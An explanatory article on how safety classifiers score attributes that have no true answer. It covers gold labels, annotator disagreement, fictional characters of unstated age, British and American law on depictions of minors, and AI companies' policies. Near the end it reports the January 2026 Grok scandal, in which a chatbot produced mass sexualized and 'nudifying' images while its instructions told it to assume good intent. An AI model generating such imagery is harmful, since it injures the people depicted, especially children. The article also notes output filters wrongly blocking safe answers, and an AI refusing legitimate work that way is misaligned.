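# Safety classifiers for attributes that have no ground truth

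## What a safety classifier does, and when its target has no true answer

A safety classifier is a model that scores a piece of content for a property named in a safety rule, so that a larger system can allow the content, block it or send it to a person for review. The content may be a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, an image or a document in a training set. The property may be violence, harassment, the presence of a child or an intention to hurt someone. Companies use classifiers because no staff could review everything that passes through a popular service. For many properties in real safety rules, it is unclear what a correct classification would be. Most reports of how well classifiers work assume that each item either has the property or lacks it, and that a careful enough person could find out which, but that assumption fails for these properties.

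The working parts are an input, a score, a threshold and an action. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a typical design. The input consists of a fixed instruction, a line about the context and the required strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the item itself: a user's prompt, a model's response, the two together, or an image. The model computes one raw number for the answer "yes" and another for "no", z_yes and z_no, and the system ignores every other word the model might have produced. The score is

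s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 1, the score is about 0.73. The threshold is the score above which the system acts, here 0.5, so this item counts as promoting violence. The formula yields a number for any question about any document, including a question that the document leaves open. A score near 0.5 can come from conflicting evidence or from no evidence at all, and the number alone does not distinguish them.

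A safety classifier can send a prompt to review instead of blocking or allowing it. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bengali-language models, computes an unsafe score and an uncertainty score, which is one minus the probability of the most likely class. It refuses a prompt if the unsafe score is at least 0.43, sends it to review if the unsafe score is lower but the uncertainty score is at least 0.45, and otherwise allows it. Its developers chose these thresholds on a small development set to balance missed unsafe prompts against needless refusals. They reserve a lower refusal threshold of 0.35 for deployments that must catch more unsafe prompts.

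### Four uses and two kinds of error

Many classifiers filter requests. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a small guard model assesses each query before the main model receives it. The guard writes a short assessment, and a pattern-matching program extracts a label from it (safe, unsafe or controversial). Other classifiers filter outputs, which is a different task because a harmful request can receive a harmless answer. For *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a coauthor read the responses to 40 prompts that were labeled "harmful" and that the automatic evaluation had recorded as answered, and found six of them safe. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports results for prompts and responses separately. On prompts, its F1 is 87.7, against 89.4 for the best model in the comparison. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.

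Developers also run classifiers over training data, to drop or tag documents and example conversations before a model learns from them. A mistake there changes what the next model learns, rather than blocking someone's message. The remaining use is grading, in which a judge model (a language model that grades content or the behaviour of other models) goes through thousands of outputs and estimates how many are toxic or unhelpful. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of estimate separately from filtering. The distinction matters because one wrong flag and one wrong pass cancel out in an estimate of how often a model produces toxic text, but add up in a filter, where one user loses a legitimate answer and another receives something the rule forbids.

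A classifier produces a false positive when it flags an item that lacks the target property, and a false negative when it passes an item that has it. In the Jev study, the output filter blocked 13 responses. The coauthor judged seven harmful and six safe, so nearly half the blocks were false positives. The sample is tiny, and the count depends on how one person interpreted "safe", so a stricter reader might have found fewer false positives.

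### Where the right answers come from

Counting errors requires an answer for each item that the dataset treats as correct, called the gold label. Developers usually produce it by asking several annotators (people, or sometimes models) to label the item and taking the majority vote. This gives a hard label, which assigns the item one category. A soft label keeps the distribution of answers. If six of ten annotators call a comment offensive and four do not, the hard label is "offensive" and the soft label is 0.6 offensive, 0.4 not offensive.

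The hard label discards the four dissenting votes, so this comment looks exactly like one that all ten annotators found offensive. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) call the underlying idea the "single ground truth" assumption. They point out that a majority vote can be wrong even where a truth exists, since the real experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks. With a soft label, someone must still decide what share of annotators is enough, and Guerdan and colleagues call that cutoff a policy determination. The comment above counts as offensive with a cutoff of 0.5 but not with one of 0.7.

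Statisticians have long had a more refined method than voting, and Xu and Jurgens trace it to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. It assumes that each item has one hidden true label, then uses the pattern of disagreement to estimate that label and how often each annotator errs. This is sensible for a medical scan, where the patient either has the disease or does not. But the method treats all disagreement as error, so it is only as good as the assumption that each item has a true label.

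### Four kinds of target

A user's age has a true value, though the classifier cannot observe it. Accuracy is the share of users whose age group the classifier gets right, and a developer can measure it on a sample of people whose birth dates are known. If a sixteen-year-old and a nineteen-year-old send the same message, a classifier that takes only the message as input cannot be right about both, which limits how accurate it can be.

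If a novel gives a character's age as 34, that age is a fact stipulated by the work. The author made it true by writing it down, and anyone can check it on the page, so a classifier is accurate if it reads the text correctly. But a narrator may lie, or the work may contradict itself. David Lewis discussed contradictions in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983). Dr Watson's one war wound is in his shoulder in some passages and in his leg in others, and Lewis came to favour counting each location as true in the stories while denying that Watson was wounded in both places. A classifier needs a similar convention when a work gives conflicting ages for one character. A stipulated fact can also become a hidden one, for example if chapter one gives the age but the classifier receives only chapter nine.

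Offensiveness is a contested judgement, meaning that informed people disagree about it because their standards differ. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) compared ratings from more than 100 crowd raters with gold labels from trust and safety experts on 350 conversations between people and chatbots. The disagreements followed patterns that random carelessness would not produce. Homan et al. traced these patterns to the structure and content of the dialogues and to the raters' reasons. Accuracy on a contested judgement is agreement with a particular group, so an accuracy figure is incomplete unless it specifies the group. A classifier might score well against the experts' labels and poorly against the crowd's without malfunctioning.

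An attribute is indeterminate when nothing in the text or the world settles its value. Suppose a three-line story says only that someone is waiting for a train in the rain. Nothing settles that person's age. Annotators will still give an age if the form requires one, and a classifier will return a score, but the gold label can only record a guess or a convention. Accuracy against that label measures how well the classifier reproduces the guess or convention.

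Annotators can agree on an attribute even when the text leaves it undetermined. All ten may label a character "adult" simply because readers tend to picture an adult unless something suggests otherwise, and the item will then look like one of the cleanest in the dataset. Contested judgements usually produce split votes, but indeterminate attributes may not. Guerdan and colleagues use "indeterminate" more broadly, for any rating task in which several answers can be correct, whether through ambiguity or principled disagreement. The narrower sense is worth keeping because asking more annotators can establish what a population finds offensive, but it can't establish a character's age when the story leaves it open.

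### Why philosophers hold that fictional characters are incomplete

The Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden (1893–1970) argued that a literary work is a schematic object with "places of indeterminacy", so the person at the station need not have a definite age that the author left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roman Ingarden* gives the example of what a character had for breakfast. A real person ate something or nothing, even if everyone has forgotten, but for a character there is often no answer. Readers fill such gaps from their own background assumptions. Ingarden allowed that many different fillings of one work are legitimate, though some are more faithful to it than others. A reader who pictures a thirty-year-old at the station has therefore made no mistake, but has not discovered the person's age. Philosophers who follow Alexius Meinong's theory of nonexistent objects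 reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018) explains their view, Sherlock Holmes is not right-handed, left-handed or ambidextrous, yet he does have the property of being one of the three. By the same reasoning, a character can have some age without having any particular age.

Stories are incomplete, but more is true in a story than its text states, and Lewis's *Truth in Fiction* (1978) is the classic account of what else is true. Lewis considers the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if some such world where the claim holds is closer to our own world than any such world where it fails. A second version instead measures closeness to the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. On this account, Holmes has a liver, although no story mentions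 it, because worlds where he lacks one are needlessly strange. But it is not true in the stories that his liver is of average size, or that it is of unusual size, because worlds of both kinds match equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with each version. The first makes too much true: if Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, that is true in the Holmes stories. Under the second, "God exists" is true in a Victorian novel that never touches on religion, because nearly all Victorians believed it. On either version, a retired judge with grandchildren is an adult even if the story gives no age, while for the figure at the station neither "adult" nor "not adult" is true. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, state the general point that for some claims, neither the claim nor its negation is true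 in the fiction.

*Fictional Reality* (Blumberg and Holguín 2024) disputes Lewis's remark that it is "absurd" to suppose such questions have answers, arguing that they do have answers, which nobody can ever know. Its main example is the television series *JAG*, which ends with a coin in mid-air; the toss will decide which of two lovers gives up a job to join the other. Viewers can sensibly wonder how it landed and give heads a probability of one half. If Lewis were right, a viewer who knows that the series leaves the result open should be certain that "it landed heads" is not true in the story, and should have nothing to wonder about. The argument has some force as an account of how people talk about fiction, but it would still leave a classifier's builders unable to check a gold label, because a character's unstated age would be a fact that no investigation could uncover. It would change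 what a score can mean, since 0.8 for "adult" could be a reasonable degree of belief about the character, while on Lewis's account it can at best be a prediction about readers.

### Intent

Intent can fall under more than one of the four kinds. Someone who asks which common medicines are dangerous together may be a nurse, a worried parent or a person planning harm. The user knows which, so the intent is a hidden fact. Another user, furious with a former colleague, asks how to find a home address but has not decided what to do with it. This user's intent is unformed, so what they do next week will not show that "malicious" or "harmless" was the true label today. A novelist may want a scene in which a chemist plans a poisoning. The chemist's intent is murderous because the story makes it so, and it is separate from the novelist's own intent. If an annotation form has only the question "Is there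 harmful intent?", one annotator may answer about the chemist and another about the novelist, and their disagreement will look like a difference in standards.

### What a developer can do instead

When an attribute has no true answer, or none that can be found, a developer can instead train the classifier to predict how people judge it. Those judgments are real and measurable, and soft labels are one way to train on them. But when a story doesn't give a character's age, the classifier learns how readers fill in the missing age, which the safety rule was presumably not written to regulate.

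When an attribute has no true answer, a written rule can define a correct one. If a policy states how to treat characters of unstated age, for example, a policy-reading classifier (a language model that receives the policy text with each item) can be right or wrong about those characters. But the people who wrote the policy could have chosen a different answer, so high accuracy under the policy is not evidence that the policy is good.

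The remaining strategy is to choose an action that does not depend on the attribute. For example, a safe completion gives as much help as policy allows, whatever the user may have intended. Sending the item to a human reviewer usually does not qualify. A reviewer may be able to find out a user's age, but a reviewer judging the three-line story has only the text that the classifier had.

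## Deciding what the label asserts

Suppose a safety rule treats fictional characters under 18 differently from adults. The question "Is this character under 18?" has no answer for a character described only as a person waiting for a train in the rain. A developer who wants labels for such characters has to give annotators a different question, one they can answer from the text. Every later score and accuracy figure will then be about that question.

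Developers often make this kind of substitution informally. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) studied how data scientists choose what their models predict. The data scientists started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed a good enough stand-in for the concept they cared about. They weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity and cost, and often admitted that the result was imperfect. But the label can easily keep the name of the original concept. According to *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021), an age label may record an age that the person reported, that someone worked out from other data, or that an annotator guessed from the person's appearance.

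### Four replacement questions

*Does the text state an age?* This is the easiest question to check. *ReportAGE* (2021), a project to find Twitter users' ages from their own posts, had five annotators decide whether each tweet reported its author's exact age. On the 1,000 tweets that all five labeled, agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.80. The annotators still needed a convention for what counts as stating an age. For example, they counted a tweet whose author gave no age but mentioned turning 20 the next day. The drawback is that many texts state no age, including 68% of the 11,000 labeled tweets, even though all of them had already matched a search. In fiction, the "no age" label would put a retired judge with grandchildren in the same class as the figure at the station.

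A label can assert which of a listed set of cues are present. *S-VoCAL* (Berthe-Pardo, Michel and colleagues, 2026) labels characters in 192 novels by age so that synthetic audiobooks can give them suitable voices. Its guidelines put a stated age first, then age relative to another character, then plain words such as "child", then signs of a stage of life. Annotators left uncertain cases blank. Two people labeled 293 characters as child, teenager, adult or senior, and their kappa was only 0.56. Agreement, measured as F1, was 0.90 for adults and 0.44 for teenagers. The teenager figure is rough because there were only ten of them, but an under-18 rule needs labels that are precise at the boundary between teenagers and adults. The annotators also worked from literary study websites instead of the novels, so other readers had already done some of the interpreting.

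Those annotators used the cues to choose a category. A pure cue label records only that the text mentions a school or a grandchild, and someone else draws the conclusion. Such labels miss any cue that nobody thought to list, and they do not settle how much each cue should count. *Reading the Reader from a Distance* (Geybels, 2023), a thesis on age in fiction, describes a compromise in which annotators marked a character's age as "high" certainty if the text mentioned it and "medium" if they inferred it from context. Geybels warns that such inference can perpetuate age norms. If annotators mark characters as old because they are forgetful, the dataset will reflect their assumption that old people are forgetful.

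A label can assert what most readers would conclude about a character's age. Research on faces openly uses this kind of standard, as do some legal tests of apparent age. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) used 7,591 photographs, each labeled with the person's real age and an "apparent age", the mean of about 38 viewers' guesses. Their models estimated that guesses for one face typically spread by about 4.2 years. Viewers also tend to guess too high for young faces and too low for old ones. The high guesses are dangerous for an under-18 rule because some minors will be labeled as adults. A developer can measure this bias in photographs by comparing the guesses with real ages, but a character whose age the story leaves open has no real age to compare with.

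If readers' guesses about a character's age followed a bell curve centered on 19, with the same 4.2-year spread, about 40% of readers would guess under 18, but the hard label would still be "adult".

*Does a given policy clause apply?* This question has an answer wherever the clause is clear, though the answer may have little to do with age. Choosing the right clause is also harder than noticing that something is wrong. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, on whether content broke a written rule and which rule it broke. Jev picked the exact rule more often, but neither model was close to perfect. Laya often behaved like a general detector of violations, and a label from such a model might mean little more than that the content looks bad.

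People and models don't apply clauses by their wording alone. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), language models' verdicts on whether someone had broken a rule depended on the rule's purpose as well as its text, much as human verdicts do. Considering purpose is often sensible, but an annotator who thinks a clause exists to protect children may apply it to a character its wording doesn't cover.

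The table applies all four questions to the same characters. It uses an invented clause: "Treat a character as a minor if the text gives an age under 18 or describes the character as a school pupil."

| Character | States an age? | Cues present | Most readers | Clause applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man whose age the novel gives as 34 | Yes | Stated age | Adult | No |
| A retired judge with grandchildren | No | Retirement, grandchildren | Adult | No |
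| A pupil in the last year of school | No | School year | Probably divided | Yes |
| The person at the station | No | None | Probably adult | No |

The pupil may well be 18, and then "yes" is correct under the clause but wrong about age. The judge and the person at the station get the same answer in three of the four columns, and only the cues show that one answer rests on evidence and the other on a default. A developer can store several of these answers side by side, but combining them all in one column headed "minor" obscures what each one means.

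### Construct validity

Social scientists have a vocabulary for this problem, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computer science. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. An operationalization is a procedure for measuring it indirectly, such as looking up someone's income. Construct validity is the extent to which the measurements capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree and that establishing it takes argument as well as statistics.

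One of their examples concerns American healthcare programs that offer extra help to patients with complex conditions. The programs were meant for the patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the models that chose the patients predicted care costs instead. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, much lower than expected given racial health disparities in the United States. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong target.

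Jacobs and Wallach's account of measuring height shows why adding annotators cannot settle an unstated age. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. For the person at the station there is no h, so the mean of many guesses describes only the readers. Repeatability is no help either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same framework to judge models, separates reliability (whether scores stay stable over time) from validity. A judge model that returns "adult" every time it receives the three-line story is perfectly reliable, and its answer is still not a measurement of the character's age.

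Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, several of which a developer can check. Content validity concerns whether the procedure covers the whole concept and nothing else. A cue list made up entirely of school words fails on characters who do not attend school. Discriminant validity is poor if the measurements track something they should not, for example if a "minor" score rises whenever a character is poor or speaks in dialect. Convergent validity means agreement with already validated measures of the same thing. Two classifiers trained on similar readers' guesses will tend to agree, so their agreement is almost no evidence that either is a good basis for the rule. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurements, including which stories a filter removes.

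For an indeterminate attribute, the most honest fix is often to rename the label to a claim that a dataset can support, such as "most readers in this sample pictured an adult." The developer must then argue separately that the safety rule should depend on what readers picture.

### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Even a well-chosen question leaves annotators unsure whose standards to use. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of settling this. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they learn to apply one view, which the developer writes down in guidelines.

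To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third group, a control, answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

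| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The descriptive group's figures imply a Pₑ of about 67%, so its 74% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20. The control group's form read like a request to apply a standard, but its members agreed no more than the people giving their personal opinions, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed on. Many real annotation forms probably resemble the control group's. The experiment is small, though, and high agreement does not show that the guidelines were good.

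Descriptive annotation fits a developer who wants to know how readers picture a character, or how acceptable users would find a decision. It needs a defined population and, according to Röttger and colleagues, dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators per item to give a representative picture. Prescriptive annotation fits a company that must enforce its own content policy. It also opens the chosen view to criticism, because outsiders can read the guidelines. But no guidelines cover every case, and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgment.

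Mixing descriptive and prescriptive annotation spoils a dataset because nobody can interpret the disagreements afterwards. Suppose six annotators mark a character as an adult and four as a minor. In a descriptive dataset, the four minority labels are data, and deleting them misrepresents readers' opinions. In a prescriptive dataset, the split suggests a mistake or a gap in the guidelines, and someone should find out which and fix it. If some annotators gave their impressions while others applied a policy, neither treatment is right. Taking the majority vote would discard some genuine opinions and keep some errors, and a model trained on the result would reflect neither the readers nor the policy.

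A single project can use both approaches. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) splits hate speech into five components, such as the target group and the possible consequences, and lets developers decide how strictly to define each one. A form about fictional characters could similarly have a prescriptive question about stated ages and a separate descriptive one about readers' impressions. For the prescriptive part, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends recording which guideline the annotator relied on along with the label. Most projects discard that information, so a later reader cannot tell whether an annotator chose "minor" because of a stated age, a school setting, or a guess.

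### Judging facts and judging violations

A popular shortcut is to have annotators record facts and let a program apply the rule. If a policy forbids fried food, annotators mark whether each meal contains fried food, and the program labels the meals that do as violations. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested whether this gives the same answers as showing people the rule and asking whether an item breaks it (*Judging facts, judging norms*, 2023).

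They invented four codes, each of which forbade three features:

- The dress code, for an office or school, banned high skin exposure, text or images on clothing, and short shorts or skirts.
- The school meal policy banned high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- The apartment pet code banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance.
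- The forum guidelines banned negative comments about sensitive personal characteristics, threats, and obscene language.

Each setting had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 crowd workers labeled each item in each condition. In the factual condition, annotators saw no rule and marked whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted an annotator's response as a violation if it marked any feature as present. In the normative condition, annotators read the rule, decided whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Logically, the two procedures should produce the same violations.

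In all four settings, the factual condition produced more violations. The average difference in the share of annotators whose answers amounted to a violation was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Annotators who knew the rule were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 features as present. The difference between conditions was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals on which the factual annotators disagreed substantially, it was significant for 63%.

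The researchers then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using the normative labels as the correct answers. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding noise to 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. On comments, using a larger language model with the factual labels improved accuracy by about 2%. Using the smaller model with normative labels improved it by about 5.5%, although results on comments varied a good deal between training runs.

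Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give people the benefit of the doubt when judging violations, because a mistaken finding of violation may harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The gap remained when they told the factual group what the features were for, such as judging whether a meal was healthy. Neither the order of the questions nor wording in terms of compliance made a significant difference. But the team did not explicitly test why the gap arises, as Balagopalan told Zewe in *Study*, an MIT news article.

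The gap might be smaller in ordinary traffic, which has more obvious cases, because the researchers deliberately picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. The model comparison also takes normative labels as the standard, which favors models trained on them. Someone who believes that a judge should establish the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically could say that the lenient annotators were wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues treat this as an open question. But if a developer wants to reproduce how people apply a rule, the experiment is strong evidence that a list of facts is not an adequate substitute for their judgments.

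### Classifiers built from feature detectors

The finding applies directly to a common design in which separate detectors look for features and a fixed rule combines them. A classifier for characters who are minors might detect mentions of school, living with parents and being young, and flag a character if any detector fires. If annotators labeled those features without seeing the rule, the classifier will probably flag characters that people applying the rule would not. Combining detectors also adds errors. If three detectors each fire wrongly on 5% of adult characters, independently of one another, at least one will fire wrongly on about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³).

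The gap may run in the opposite direction for some rules. If annotators give the benefit of the doubt because false accusations seem harmful, they could lean toward finding violations of a rule about children's safety, since missing one may seem worse. The invented codes were too mild to test this. A developer can find out by having annotators label the same sample of items both ways.

There is a good case for feature detectors all the same. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a system in which a language model lists who might be affected if an assistant answered a request, what harmful or beneficial actions could follow, and what effects those would have. It rates the likelihood, extent and immediacy of each effect. A separate formula computes harmfulness as

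H = Σ γ · W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · W_immediacy,

where the sum runs over all the listed effects, the Ws are weights and γ discounts benefits and delayed effects. The formula has just 28 adjustable numbers. On public tests of harmful requests the system averaged an F1 of 0.81, while existing moderation systems averaged below 0.72.

Anyone can read and dispute those 28 numbers. After fitting, defamation had the largest weight of any category of harmful action, ahead of harm to children, and a benefit counted for less than 8% as much as a harm. A reviewer who finds that ordering absurd can change it directly, but might never discover it in a classifier that maps text straight to a verdict. Revising the policy also takes less work. If a company decides that school pupils should no longer automatically count as minors, it can keep its cue labels and change only how it combines them,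 while verdicts collected under the old policy may need replacing. The same saving in work attracts developers who build preference labels from recorded attributes.

One way to reconcile the two positions is to keep the features and learn how to combine them from people's verdicts under the rule. Li and colleagues did something close to this by fitting their weights to 500 requests labelled harmful or benign. Those requests came from a synthetic dataset, however, so the result does not show that fitting would close the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found. Zewe's article mentions a related idea, training a model on factual labels and then fine-tuning it on a small number of normative ones, but the researchers had not yet tried it. Fitting could correct for a feature that annotators consistently mark too often. It would have more trouble with close calls, where the recorded features may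 be identical for a character whom people would flag and one whom they would let pass.

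## Writing a rule for a fictional character's age

Close calls like these are common when a rule bans sexual content involving minors and the possible minor is a fictional character. Legislators have faced the same difficulty, because some criminal laws cover drawings and computer-generated images as well as photographs. A court cannot look up the birth date of someone who exists only in a drawing, so the statute has to set a different test for the jury. British and American lawmakers have chosen different tests, and American courts struck one of them down.

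### British law and the impression an image conveys

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* makes it an offence to possess certain pornographic and obscene images of children. The offence is aimed at cartoons, drawings and other images that are not photographs. Section 65 defines a child as a person under 18 and covers both real and imaginary children. A person in an image counts as a child if "the impression conveyed by the image" is that the person is a child, or if that is the "predominant impression" even though some of the physical characteristics shown are not a child's.

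This is close to labeling characters by what most readers would conclude, with a jury in place of the readers. The jury does not have to estimate a hidden age, because the Act makes the impression decisive. Since the impression need only be "predominant", an image that otherwise conveys a child is still covered if the character has one adult feature. Section 65 has no exception for a stated adult age, so a caption giving the character's age as 25 could matter only so far as it changed the impression.

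According to *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, the jury decides the age of a child in an indecent photograph, and expert evidence about it is inadmissible. This is a little surprising, since viewers tend to overestimate the age of young faces. But prosecutors can avoid many of the hard cases. Under the guidance, they may not need to resolve a "borderline" image when it is one of many, and no prosecution can start without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. A classifier has to score every item, including those a prosecutor would set aside, so vagueness that is tolerable in a statute can do more damage in a filter.

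The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* protects legitimate fiction mainly through rules about the work as a whole. According to its explanatory notes, an image that would seem pornographic on its own may fall outside the offence if it is integral to a mainstream film. The Act also excludes films that the British Board of Film Classification has classified, but the exclusion lapses if someone extracts a scene for sexual arousal. A classifier that receives a single frame cannot apply these rules, however well it predicts the impression of age.

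Parliament went further in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 107 creates an offence covering pornographic images of sexual activity with someone under 16. The jury must decide whether a reasonable person would think that the image realistically portrays real people, at least one of whom "is, or is pretending to be, under 16". The section therefore covers adults who play children, but not a drawing that nobody would mistake for a real person. It could cover a generated image that passed for a photograph of real people. The reasonable person may also consider sound or information associated with the image, such as a title or description, but in a possession case only if the accused possessed it too.

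Section 107 has an exception for pretence that nobody could believe. A person is not pretending to be under 16 if it is "fanciful" that they really are under 16 in the way pretended. In a human rights memorandum on the legislation, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the Home Office explained that the government did not intend to catch someone who is clearly an adult and whose only marker of childhood is a school uniform. A classifier that flags someone on any single cue from a list that includes school uniforms would get that case wrong.

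Section 72 of the same Act extends the older impression test to software. In England and Wales it will be an offence to make, possess or supply a program made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition of those images includes the non-photographic images banned in 2009. The Scottish version is narrower, covering only indecent photographs and images that look like them. Neither section 72 nor section 107 had come into force by August 2026. Section 111, in force since June, lets the government create legal defences for authorised testers who check whether a technology can produce prohibited material. Without a defence, a developer who generated such images to test a filter could be committing a crime.

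### American law and "appears to be"

The US Congress tried a test based on appearance in 1996. The Child Pornography Prevention Act banned sexually explicit images of what "is, or appears to be" a minor, along with images promoted in a way that conveyed that impression. The Supreme Court held both provisions unconstitutional in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because they banned too much lawful speech.

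The official syllabus, a summary issued with the decision, explains the reasoning. Earlier cases had allowed governments to ban obscene works and sexual images made by abusing real children. Material is obscene only if the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The 1996 law required none of these things, and it also covered images made with youthful-looking adults or by computer, where no child had taken part. Someone who owned a film with one explicit scene could face severe punishment, whatever the film's merit. The encyclopedia article *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002)* (Ward, 2009) names *Romeo and Juliet* and *Traffic* among the films at risk.

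The government argued for a narrower reading, in which the law only shifted the burden to the accused to prove that an image was lawful. The Court found that this raised "serious constitutional difficulties". The defence that Congress had provided did not cover possession, and it did not cover computer-made images even if the accused could show that no child had been harmed.

The Court objected that apparent age alone did not identify the material the government could ban, and its ruling did not depend on apparent age being too hard to judge. A classifier can have the same problem if it accurately predicts which characters look young, but looking young is not a good enough reason to remove the work.

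Congress tried again in 2003 with section 1466A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers a "visual depiction of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and the minor need not exist. Prosecutors must show either that the image depicts a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene, or that it "is, or appears to be" of a minor in one of a shorter list of acts and lacks serious value. The second test keeps the phrase from 1996 but adds the requirement about value. The section defines "visual depiction" and "graphic" but gives juries no method for establishing the age of a minor who does not exist.

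These provisions all concern images. Other laws may apply to prose, but these definitions are little help to a developer whose chatbot writes stories, because a story has no picture to convey an impression of age and may barely describe the character's appearance. For text, the company therefore has to rely mostly on its own rule.

### What the companies prohibit

The large AI companies go beyond these statutes by banning sexual content about minors in text as well as images. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits sexualizing minors in fictional settings and roleplay, and defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of local law. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, barred the models from ever producing sexual content involving minors. An age limit of 18 does not by itself determine how to treat a character who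 has no age.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had a similar ban. pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a copy of Grok 4's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it was last active in December 2025. Its list of disallowed activities includes creating child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions". The instructions also set out how much evidence Grok needed before refusing. Grok was to decline queries that showed "clear intent" to engage in a disallowed activity, and to answer queries that did not. It was to assume good intent and avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence. One of the examples was that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily imply underage.

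The example addresses a real problem, because people often call adult women girls, and a model that took the word as proof of childhood would refuse many innocent requests. But "teenage" covers the seven years from 13 to 19, and five of those are under 18. If the ages of teenage characters were spread evenly and nothing else were known, about 71% of them would be minors. The word is therefore evidence, though not proof, that a character is under 18, but the instruction classed that inference as an assumption made without evidence.

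A classifier that chose the more likely age would treat that character as a minor, but the same character could pass under a rule that required "clear" evidence. xAI's instructions also placed no restrictions on dark or violent themes in fictional adult sexual content, so misjudging the age could allow violent sexual content about a minor.

Another difficulty with looking for clear intent is that a system infers intent from the request, while the British impression test applies to the finished image. If a user asks for a picture of a character without mentioning age, the image generator still has to give the character an apparent age. The character may look like a child even though nothing in the request suggested it. A rule for images therefore needs a check on the output, even if the check on requests works perfectly.

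### Grok in January 2026

In January 2026 these instructions became part of a public scandal. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that requests for sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images averaged nearly 6,700 an hour by early that month. Several governments and US states opened investigations, and others banned the service. California's Attorney General announced an investigation into sexual AI images of women and children on January 14, according to a footnote in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

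Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* then described the same lines in the safety guidelines on xAI's public GitHub page, which xAI had last updated two months earlier. It concluded that Grok's programming "could make it likely" to generate child sexual abuse material, despite the explicit ban. X declined to comment.

That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the instruction caused the images. Showing that would require comparing Grok's outputs with and without the line, holding everything else fixed, and knowing which instructions were running at the time. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which xAI said it had tweaked Grok's prompts and shared the details on GitHub, but outsiders cannot confirm from a published prompt alone that it is the one in use. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining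 Its Instructions* argues more broadly that written instructions are poor evidence of how a system performs, and that assessors must examine its outputs. So the line about "teenage" does not establish why Grok failed, just as xAI's written ban on fictional depictions did not establish that it was safe.

The events are also an imperfect test of a rule about fictional characters, because much of the outcry concerned altered images of real people. A real person has a true age, whether or not the system has a record of it. For those images, consent and the person's actual age mattered more than how to interpret a character.

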